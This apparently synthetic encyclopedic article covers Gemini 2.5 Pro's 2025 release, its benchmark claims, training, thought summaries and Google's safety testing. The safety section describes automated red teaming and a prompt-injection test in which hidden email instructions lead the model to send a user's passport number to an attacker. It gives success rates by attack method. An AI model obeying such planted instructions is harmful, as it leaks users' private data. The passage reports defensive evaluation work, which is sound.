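# Gemini 2.5 Pro: its 2025 release and technical report

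## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its benchmark results

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google released an experimental version on 25 March 2025, replaced it twice over the next ten weeks, and declared the model generally available on 17 June 2025, meaning that it was stable and ready for production. Google has since released two newer generations, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 in autumn 2026, so the scores of 2.5 Pro are now of historical interest.

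Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, image or sound that such a model reads or writes; an English word is often one or two tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video and answers in text. Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, is one million. That is enough for all of *Moby Dick* or about three hours of video, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family.

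Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a thinking model, which means that Google trained it to produce intermediate reasoning before it answers. Earlier Gemini models answered at once. Google introduced thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model launched in December 2024, and made it standard with the 2.5 series. Thinking made responses slower. *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, a launch-day review in the newsletter Interconnects, complained that the model reasoned at length even over basic queries, while the rival products Claude and Grok let users switch reasoning off.

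### Versions, access and prices

Google DeepMind's chief technology officer announced the experimental version in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Developers could try it in Google AI Studio, a web tool for building with Google's models, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could select it in the Gemini app. Access through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, was due within weeks. Google had not yet set a price, and it published no model card (a short document on a model's design, limits and safety results) that day. Kavukcuoglu also promised a context window of two million tokens "soon", but the figure in the June technical report was still one million.

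The paid version came on 4 April, as a "public preview". Until then, as SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reported, a developer could send the model 25 requests a day; paying customers could now send up to 2,000 a minute. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the official notice, kept the experimental version free at the lower limits. Willison, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*, recorded the rates:

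| Length of prompt | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200,000 tokens | $1.25 | $10 |
| Above 200,000 tokens | $2.50 | $15 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. List prices somewhat understate what a thinking model costs to use, because Google bills the reasoning as output. For example, a Gemini 2.5 Pro request with a 10,000-token prompt, 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer costs about 11 cents, 9 of them for the reasoning.

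On 6 May Google released a second preview, two weeks early so that developers would have it before the company's I/O conference. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) presented it as a coding update at the same price. It replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web applications built by models (Willison, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). Google redirected the March model's name to the new version, so developers who had built on the March preview got the May one automatically.

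Whether developers benefited from the May version depended on what they were building. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares it with the earlier version on eleven benchmarks. The May version scored higher on the two tests of writing and editing code, LiveCodeBench (75.6% against 70.4%) and Aider Polyglot. It scored lower on the other nine, mostly by a point or two, though on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 it fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. Google described this as similar performance overall with a significant gain in code, which is fair but incomplete. Several of the losses are small enough to be noise, but the drop on all nine suggests that the gain in code came with a real loss in other areas.

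The third preview, released on 5 June, recovered most of the earlier losses. Google said that it had improved the style and structure of the answers in response to feedback, and it added thinking budgets, which let developers limit the number of tokens used for intermediate reasoning. *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains* noted that the price stayed at $1.25 and $10. On 17 June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announced general availability of the 5 June version, with no change to the model or its price, and said that Google would switch off the May preview in two days. Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, linked to the new technical report the same day.

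### First place on LMArena

Google's most prominent claim at launch concerned LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting each model's wins would reward whichever model met weak opponents. LMArena therefore fits a statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, to all the votes together: it assigns every AI model a score such that the differences between scores best account for who beat whom. On this scale, which resembles that of chess ratings, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of their meetings equal to

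1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

By June, according to the technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 Elo points above its 2024 predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the Elo formula, voters should prefer the newer model about 67% of the time.

The lead over competitors was much smaller. Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, put it at 40 points at launch over Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Forty points give an expected win rate of 56%, which is a modest preference in any single comparison but an unusual lead for the leaderboard, where a new leader is normally barely ahead. Sharma called it the largest jump ever; Interconnects ranked it second, after GPT-4 Turbo's jump past Claude 1. The lead narrowed when OpenAI updated GPT-4o the day after Google's launch. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, written soon afterwards, lists Gemini at 1437 and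 the new GPT-4o at 1406, a 31-point gap that gives an expected win rate of 54%. Gemini's 5 June preview later reached 1470.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) questioned how much such a lead is worth. It examined two million LMArena votes on 243 models and argued that the site's practices favoured a few large companies, including Google. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. It later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

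"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized Chatbot Arena for allowing private testing. Companies could enter unreleased models under code names (Gemini 2.5 Pro ran as "nebula"), see how they scored, and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a finite number of votes. If a company enters ten equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick the luckiest and publish a score that is too high.

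Singh and colleagues also objected to the distribution of data. LMArena showed models from the largest companies far more often than others, and each showing gives the developer a prompt and a vote to learn from. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all such data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from the month before, had already noted the risk that models overfit to the kinds of prompt popular on the site.

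Arena, as the organisation behind the leaderboard is now called, answered each point. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It argued that gains on ArenaHard are weak evidence about human votes, because the benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. It also argued that the advantage from selecting the highest-scoring variant fades as new votes arrive after release. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less after more. If a developer had tested more than ten variants of a model in parallel, Arena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

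The developer Simon Willison was not satisfied with Arena's first public replies. He argued that if a company can try dozens of models and quietly drop the ones that score poorly, the leaderboard rewards gaming, whatever the size of the statistical error. This seems right, and Arena's calculation does not address it. New votes remove the effect of luck, but a variant that suits the habits of LMArena's voters and is no better at anything else still keeps its advantage.

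On Arena's figures, selecting lucky variants would add eleven points, about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch lead, so it cannot explain the model's first place. Tuning to voters' taste could explain more of the lead, but nobody has measured how much. Style certainly affects the ranking. Kavukcuoglu read the model's position as a sign of "high-quality style", and the June preview gained 24 points with an update to how answers were written and formatted.

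### The March table and the "meaningful margins"

Benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers do not depend on taste. Kavukcuoglu claimed that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Readers can check this against Google's own comparison, which the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (16 April 2025) gives in full. The table below shows the main results from March beside those Google published in June, in each case with the best rival Google listed. All figures are percentages and, except on SWE-bench Verified, come from a single attempt per problem.

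| Benchmark | Gemini, March | Best rival, March | Gemini, June | Best rival, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 18.8 | 14.0 (o3-mini) | 21.6 | 20.3 (o3) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.0 | 80.2 (Grok 3) | 86.4 | 83.3 (o3) |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.5 (o3-mini) | 88.0 | 92.7 (o4-mini) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 70.4 | 74.1 (o3-mini) | 74.2 | 75.8 (o4-mini) |
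| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 68.6 | 64.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 82.2 | 79.6 (o3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), single attempt | – | – | 59.6 | 72.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified, multiple attempts | 63.8 | 70.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet; setting not stated) | 67.2 | 80.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.9 | 62.5 (GPT-4.5) | 54.0 | 48.6 (o3) |
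| MMMU (questions about images) | 81.7 | 76.0 (Grok 3) | 82.0 | 82.9 (o3) |

The full March comparison has twelve benchmarks. Google listed no rival on two of them. Gemini led on seven of the other ten and trailed on SWE-bench Verified, LiveCodeBench and SimpleQA, the last by almost ten points.

Gemini's margins on the seven benchmarks varied widely. On MRCR, a test of finding and connecting details in a long text, it scored 94.5% at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, a clearly meaningful lead over the next best model, GPT-4.5, at 64.0%. Its 4.8-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam was also respectable, although o3-mini was tested only on the questions without images. The 3.8-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to seven or eight of its 198 questions. The 0.2-point lead on AIME 2025 is a tie, since each of the contest's 30 problems is worth more than three points.

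A single-attempt score uses one answer per problem, while a multiple-attempts score lets the developer generate several and choose among them. xAI took the most common of 64 answers from Grok 3, which reached 93.3% on AIME 2025 this way. With several attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA Diamond. Both scores were above Gemini's, as Buntz (2025) pointed out on launch day in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*. Counting such scores reduces Gemini's leads from seven to four. Google's comparison sensibly lists them on separate rows, since generating 64 answers takes far more computation than generating one. Kavukcuoglu limited the claim about GPQA and AIME to results without such techniques. The broader claim about common benchmarks had no such limit, and it was true of some benchmarks, but Gemini was level or behind on others.

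### Why the SWE-bench figures do not line up

SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults and requests from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it open files, run commands and try again, and the quality of the scaffold affects the score. In the launch post, Google mentioned only "a custom agent setup". According to the April model card, Google's scaffold produced several complete attempts at each task, and the model then scored them itself to choose one.

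The 63.8% score from March is therefore a multiple-attempts figure. The 59.6% score from June is lower because it comes from a stricter, single-attempt test, not because the model had become worse at repairing software. June's multiple-attempts score of 67.2% is a closer comparison, and it shows an improvement of 3.4 points, assuming that Google had not changed the scaffold in between. Choosing among attempts raised the June model's score by 7.6 points.

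Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models in May, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 13 points in both settings. Gemini came last among the five models with a single-attempt score in Google's June table. Each company ran the benchmark on its own model with its own scaffold, and Google copied the published results, which its technical report says "aren't directly comparable". A gap of two or three points would therefore be meaningless. Scaffolds alone probably can't explain a 13-point gap, though that is a judgement.

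The other rows have similar problems. Google took most rivals' scores from their developers and filled gaps from public leaderboards. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's March results came from its thinking mode and others from its ordinary mode, depending on what was available. LiveCodeBench adds problems continually, and Google used a later batch in June than in March, so the rise from 70.4% to 74.2% reflects both a newer model and newer questions. The long-text test changed even more. On one million tokens, the March model scored 83.1%, while the June model scored 16.4% on a harder version.

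### The June table

By June, competitors had caught up on several tests. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, and one or the other now led Gemini on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMMU. Gemini led on seven of the eleven benchmarks in the new table. Its clearest result was in code editing, where its Aider Polyglot score rose from 68.6% to 82.2% (or from 74.0%, using the March score for rewriting whole files). On Humanity's Last Exam, its lead had shrunk to 1.3 points. It also ranked first on SimpleQA, where it had trailed GPT-4.5 in March. Its score had risen only about a point, but the new table omitted GPT-4.5, which had scored 62.5%.

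The comparison with Google's own older model is more reliable, because Google ran both models itself under the same conditions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% on AIME 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the single-attempt score rose from 22.3% to 59.6%. The score also rose on HiddenMath-Hard, a set of problems that Google keeps private, from 44.3% to 80.5%, so most of the improvement in mathematics evidently did not come from seeing published questions during training. Google acknowledges that risk and tried to reduce it by filtering its data.

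### Where the model stands now

Individual benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, the highest of any model at its release. About three weeks later, o3 passed it with 147.1. The May version scores 143.0, consistent with its declines on the model card, and the June version scores 145.8. The 90% ranges of these estimates are several points wide and overlap, so the order of the three versions and o3's lead over the June version are likely but not certain.

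Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it still used both anchors in December 2026. Individual scores can shift slightly when new results come in. The May version scored 141 in November 2025 and has since risen to 143. The June version has stayed at 146, rounded, so it can be compared with the record 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June 2026.

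The difference is about 17 points. Epoch AI has measured the leading models improving by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 17 points would take roughly 14 months, but the field gained them in 12. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* ranked the model 24th of 165. By July Google was offering a model with about the same score, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (145.2), from the line it sells as its cheapest.

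## How the model was trained and how it reasons

Google credits Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains over Gemini 1.5 Pro to changes in the network's design and training data, and to a larger share of reinforcement learning in training. It described these changes in its technical report of 17 June 2025, which it revised in July and December. The training figures are the same in all three editions, but the July edition added measurements of the thinking budget.

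### Architecture and data

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Transformers, the standard neural networks behind language models, pass each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary transformer, every token uses all the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to only the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. The router learns which experts to choose during training, so nobody assigns subjects to them in advance.

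This design lets a model grow without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. For example, if a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, the layer stores the parameters of all 64 but uses only two experts to process each token (these numbers are illustrative; Google has not published the real ones). However, large models of this kind are prone to instability during training. Google reports that it made considerable progress on stability and that this produced a better model straight out of pre-training, but it does not explain how it achieved this.

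For pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token, Google used public web documents, code, images, audio and video, with a cutoff date of January 2025. It used new methods to filter the data and remove duplicates, and included more code than before. To keep benchmark questions out of the data, Google searched for matching strings of words, as it had for Gemini 1.5, and now also for passages with a similar meaning.

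Google also used distillation to train Flash and the smaller 2.5 models. In distillation, a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to the possible next tokens, rather than just to predict the token that came next in the text. Google stores only a few of these probabilities for each position in the text, because a full set would include one for every token in the vocabulary.

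### Training through hardware faults

Google trained the models on its own AI processors, TPUv5p chips, using several pods of 8,960 chips each, spread across multiple data centres. Each pod processed a different share of the data, and the pods combined their results before starting the next step. This keeps every copy of the model identical, but a single broken machine can hold up all the others.

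Hardware failures interrupted the training run several times an hour. Under Google's older method, each failure would have stopped training for ten minutes or more until healthy machines were available. For Gemini 2.5, the system dropped the affected group of chips, called a slice, and used the rest. The change took tens of seconds, and training then continued at about 97% of normal throughput while the slice recovered.

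In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the mistake can spread into the model. Google's system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious metrics. A healthy chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats a calculation, so comparing checksums (short numerical fingerprints of each chip's results) exposes a faulty one. The system replayed about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700. Most alarms were therefore false, but each required repeating only one step. On earlier large runs, Google could take many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to redo many steps.

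The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Around 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks, mostly to debug the model, so about 89% of the run went into steps that advanced the training.

### Post-training

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so Google first applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to sample prompts. For safety, Google collected prompts that had drawn harmful answers or needless refusals and revised the responses. People did some of this work, and the rest used recipes loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to written principles.

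The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can discover approaches that weren't in its training examples, but what it learns depends heavily on the quality of the scores.

A program can score answers to problems with checkable results, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Google says that it focused on such "verifiable rewards". Tone, helpfulness and safety have no equivalent test, so Google combined scores from a reward model and a critic. It trained the reward model to predict people's preferences, using their comparisons of candidate responses to the same prompt. The critic is a language model instructed to grade responses by a rubric. It is easier to adjust because it needs only a new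 rubric, whereas the reward model needs new human comparisons. Both can misjudge an answer, and reinforcement learning tends to teach a model to exploit such mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer verifiable rewards where they exist.

Google used more computing power for this stage than it had for Gemini 1.5 and changed the algorithm to keep longer training stable. It also added more complex tasks, including some that require several actions and the use of tools.

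### Thinking and the thinking budget

The model's intermediate reasoning also comes from reinforcement learning. Generating each token takes one pass through the network, so a model that writes out its reasoning applies more computation to a problem before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use tens of thousands of passes this way. By default, the model determines how long to think.

In the July edition of the technical report, Google tested thinking budgets from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens, doubling the limit at each step, and accuracy rose significantly on three benchmarks. The report plots the results without exact values, but the charts' scales put an upper limit on the gains. Accuracy rose by at most 25 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest (between 65% and 90%), 35 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark (between 45% and 80%), and 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate science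 (between 78% and 88%). The programming scores are not comparable with Google's main results because they come from an older batch of problems.

Doubling the budget also doubles the maximum cost of the reasoning. At the launch price of $10 per million output tokens, 1,024 tokens of reasoning cost about one cent and 32,768 cost about 33 cents. Spending 33 cents could be worthwhile for a hard mathematical problem, but not for a routine email.

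Google also published a chart of the benefit of thinking, which compares Gemini 2.0 Flash without thinking, the same model with thinking, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Only the comparison between the two versions of 2.0 Flash comes close to isolating the effect. The 2.5 models also had newer data and different training, so thinking doesn't explain all of their higher scores.

Google developed Deep Think, a mode of 2.5 Pro for especially hard problems. It explores several hypotheses in parallel and critiques them before answering. Google gave an experimental version to trusted testers and advanced users in June 2025.

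### Summaries instead of raw reasoning

Until May 2025, users of Google AI Studio could read the model's raw reasoning. At its I/O conference that month, Google replaced the raw reasoning with summaries. It also added summaries to the API, which lets other programs use the model. The API had not included raw reasoning for months.

Many developers were angry. The opening complaint in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, received 107 likes. Developers had used the raw reasoning text to see where the model misunderstood a request and correct the prompt. Some found the reasoning more candid than the answers, since it might contain a remark that the user was clearly wrong while the answer stayed polite. Another objection was that without the raw text, customers cannot check how many reasoning tokens they are paying for.

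Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that the summaries were "purely cosmetic" and could not have made answers worse, because the model still reasoned in full and the system wrote the summary afterwards. Kilpatrick added that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, but accepted that developers had good uses for it and called returning the full reasoning to AI Studio "something we can explore". In the same discussion, another reply from Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging prompts, and a product manager for the API promised earlier notice of future changes.

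"Purely cosmetic" is a fair answer to those who thought the model had become worse, but it does not address the main complaint, the loss of a debugging tool. Some developers suspected a commercial motive because competitors could use raw reasoning to distil their own models. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, made the same point about distillation in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Google's replies in the thread did not mention distillation.

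Kambhampati also doubted that the raw text was as informative as developers believed. In some experiments, models trained on false reasoning with correct results learned to solve problems just as well as models trained on carefully selected reasoning. Reinforcement learning often checks only the final answer, so the intermediate text need not explain that answer faithfully. This is a strong argument against treating the reasoning as proof of how the model reached an answer. It is a weaker argument against developers' everyday use of the text, because a misstatement of the request is a useful clue even when the rest is unreliable.

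Thought summaries continued after the 2.5 generation. Google's *Video understanding* documentation page, whose examples use the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, includes a sample API response that gives the model's thoughts as summaries.

### What the model memorized

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. To measure this, Google sampled more than 700,000 training documents, gave its models 50 tokens from each, and compared the 50 tokens they produced next with the original text. Google counted a passage as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorized if they matched to within an edit distance of 10%, or about five changed tokens.

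The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorized much less than Google's earlier models. Google ran the memorized passages through a tool that detects personal information and found none. The tool is deliberately oversensitive and produces many false alarms, which makes this result more convincing. But the test covered a sample of documents and one way of prompting, so it cannot show that the models never reveal personal data.

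Google also tried an attack that fills the model's context with a repeated token until it stops following its training and produces unrelated text. The attack used 3,750 prompts based on 125 different characters. It worked about 59% of the time on the 2.5 models, compared with 69% on the 2.0 models. When it worked on the 2.5 models, only about 0.2% of the outputs matched training data, which for one model would be four or five matches in 3,750 attempts. The matches were often boilerplate code or web content.

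### Where long context works and where it fails

A context window of one million tokens is useful for processing video, but video fills it quickly. By default, Google's system takes one frame per second on all Gemini models, so three hours of video yield 10,800 frames. At the usual 258 tokens per frame, these would need about 2.8 million tokens, more than the model can accept. Google also trained the 2.5 models to work with 66 tokens per frame, which reduces the total to about 713,000.

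Sound takes up most of the remaining space. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blog post that quotes Google's documentation, puts audio at 32 tokens per second. With the frames, that makes 98 tokens per second, or 1,058,400 for three hours. The context window is exactly 1,048,576 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, so the longest video with sound that fits is about two hours and 58 minutes. Google's "about 3 hours" is accurate, but a video that long leaves almost no room for anything else.

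The smaller frames reduce accuracy only slightly. Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić (2025), in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, reported 84.7% on the VideoMME benchmark at low resolution, against 85.2% at the normal setting. Sampling one frame per second is a more serious limit for fast action, because the model receives no images of what happens between frames.

The model can find small details in long videos. Google asked it three times about a T-shirt that appears for one second in a 46-minute video. It named the right colour every time and placed the scene within three seconds of the correct moment. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the colour right once and the time wrong in all three attempts.

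Tests on long texts show a sharper decline. LOFT measures retrieval, or finding the relevant passages. MRCR-V2 is harder because the model has to tell apart eight similar items hidden in a long text and reproduce the right one. One item might be a poem about penguins in an archaic style.

| Test and length | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT, up to 128,000 tokens | 75.9% | 82.1% | 87.0% |
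| LOFT, one million tokens | 47.1% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| MRCR-V2, up to 128,000 tokens | 26.2% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| MRCR-V2, one million tokens | 12.1% | 21.0% | 16.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on its predecessor on every listed benchmark, but its MRCR-V2 score fell from 58.0% to 16.4% as the text grew to one million tokens. At that length it scored below the cheaper 2.5 Flash. None of the rivals in Google's comparison accepted a million tokens, but developers could not rely on 2.5 Pro to distinguish similar details across a full context window.

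### Gemini plays Pokémon

On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began live-streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a 1990s adventure game with mazes, puzzles and battles. The model finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang changed the setup during this run whenever difficulties arose. A second run, which began on 22 May with a fixed setup, took 406.5 hours.

The setup gave the model a lot of help. It read information from the game's memory and translated it into text, because the model struggled to interpret the screen. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model played about as well. The setup also kept a map of every explored tile and summarized the history every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini looked for mistakes. Two more instances, with specialized prompts, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang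 added the puzzle-solving instance after the model had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave and slowed down on the others.

The second run was twice as fast, but the speedup can't be credited to the model alone. The run used the May preview instead of the March version, but it also had the finished tools from the start. Zhang had also told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, to reduce errors from its training data.

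Some of the play was still impressive. The route planner found paths of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150, often with more than 100,000 tokens of context. At one point, the setup's slow button presses trapped the character on a tile. After four hours of failed attempts, the model escaped with a move that carries the player to another town. The trap could not occur in the ordinary game, so the model probably did not learn this solution from a guide.

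When the context grew significantly beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this anecdotal, but it is consistent with the fall on MRCR-V2. In both cases, the information fit in the context window, but the model used it poorly. Mistakes could also persist once they entered the summaries and goals. For example, the model spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a guard, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game.

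### What Google did not disclose

Google's account of training omits the total number of parameters, the number active for each token, the number of experts and the amount of computation. An outsider could estimate the computation from the number of chips, their speed, how efficiently they ran and the length of the run. Google names the chip and the size of a pod, but not the number of pods or the duration. The 93.4% figure does not show how efficiently the chips ran, because it measures how much of the time they were busy, not how close they came to their top speed.

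Google is similarly vague about the data mixture, listing the kinds of data but not their quantities or proportions. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also marks as "not disclosed" which Google products supply user data for training the company's flagship model. For reinforcement learning, Google mentions "algorithmic changes" but does not name the algorithm, describe the changes, or explain how it weighted the different rewards.

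Without these details, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro came from a larger network (if it was larger), better data, or more reinforcement learning.

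## What the safety tests measured and found

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyday harms, such as hate speech and leaks of private data, and for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. Outside groups also tested the model, but most of the published figures come from Google's own tests. The later edition of the technical report repeats the June 2025 results unchanged.

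### Everyday harms

Google's content policies prohibit child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Automated tests measure how often a model's answers break these policies. Google publishes only how these rates differ from Gemini 1.5 Pro's, not the rates themselves. A reduction of 4.2 points could mean that the rate fell from 50% to 45.8% or from 5% to 0.8%.

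The table shows the changes Google published in its April model card, revised in May, and updated in the June technical report. Negative numbers are better for violations, and positive numbers are better for tone and instruction following.

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | March version, April card | March version, May card | May version, May card | June report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
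| Violations, multiple languages | −2.1% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| Violations, questions about images | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Instruction following | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

On questions about images, Google reported 4.2% fewer violations in April but 1.8% more in June. Part of this change came from Google revising its evaluations, which moved the March version's result from −4.2% in the April card to −0.8% in the May card. In June, however, Google marked only the two text tests as newly updated, so the rise from −2.8% to +1.8% may reflect a real decline in the model.

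Google says its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. Google also points out that the 2.0 models had refused too many harmless requests. It trained the 2.5 models to refuse less, and a model that answers more borderline prompts has more chances to break a rule. The large gain in instruction following supports this explanation, but nobody outside Google can check it without the underlying rates or examples.

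A separate team at Google ran further tests before release, using prompts it kept from the developers. It found low violation rates overall, but higher rates for questions about images and slightly higher rates when the models' reasoning was visible. The team also checked whether the models made guesses about people that a photograph could not support. The models did so less often than Gemini 1.5, but more often for people with lighter skin than for those with darker skin.

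### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Google automated it by instructing some Gemini models to attack the model under test and others to score its answers. The attacking models used the scores to improve their next prompts. This process could produce thousands of examples an hour.

Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content in 24.3% of these tests, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of that improvement came before the 2.5 generation, since the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash had already reached 25.2%. The rate of unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

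The 24.3% figure comes from attackers that search for prompts that cause violations and refine the ones that work. Most users ask about other things, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the model's ordinary answers are dangerous. The rates are useful for comparing models under similar attacks, though an attacker and a judge built from Gemini may share blind spots with the model they are testing.

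### Hidden instructions in emails

An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. In Google's test, Gemini could summarize a user's emails and send new ones. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user asked Gemini to summarize it. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, in this case an invented passport number.

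Google tried three automated methods of writing the malicious email and tested the best email from each on 500 new conversations. The table gives the success rates; those for Gemini 1.5 Pro are calculated from the reductions Google reported.

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 98.2% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 99.4% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
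| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 87.8% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Google credits the improvement over 1.5 Pro to training the 2.5 models against such attacks. It also says that Pro is less resilient than Flash, and that Pro's greater capability limits how well the defences work. Pro was less resilient to two of the three methods, but Tree of Attacks with Pruning succeeded much less often against Pro than against Flash. An attacker who can choose the method would still succeed more often against Pro, since the best attack on Pro worked 63.8% of the time and the best on Flash 53.6%.

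These rates are far too high for a model with access to someone's inbox. Even Flash's 4.2% would be a serious problem, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. The test uses the most effective emails Google could find, so a typical malicious email would probably succeed less often, but real attackers also look for the emails that work best.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

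Google DeepMind follows its own policy for severe harms, the Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and the second, which applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in February 2025. The policy defines critical capability levels (CCLs) as capabilities at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Under the framework, the company sets a level by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities each would require.

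Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in four domains, with seven levels between them.

| Domain | Level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Uplift 1 | Substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties |
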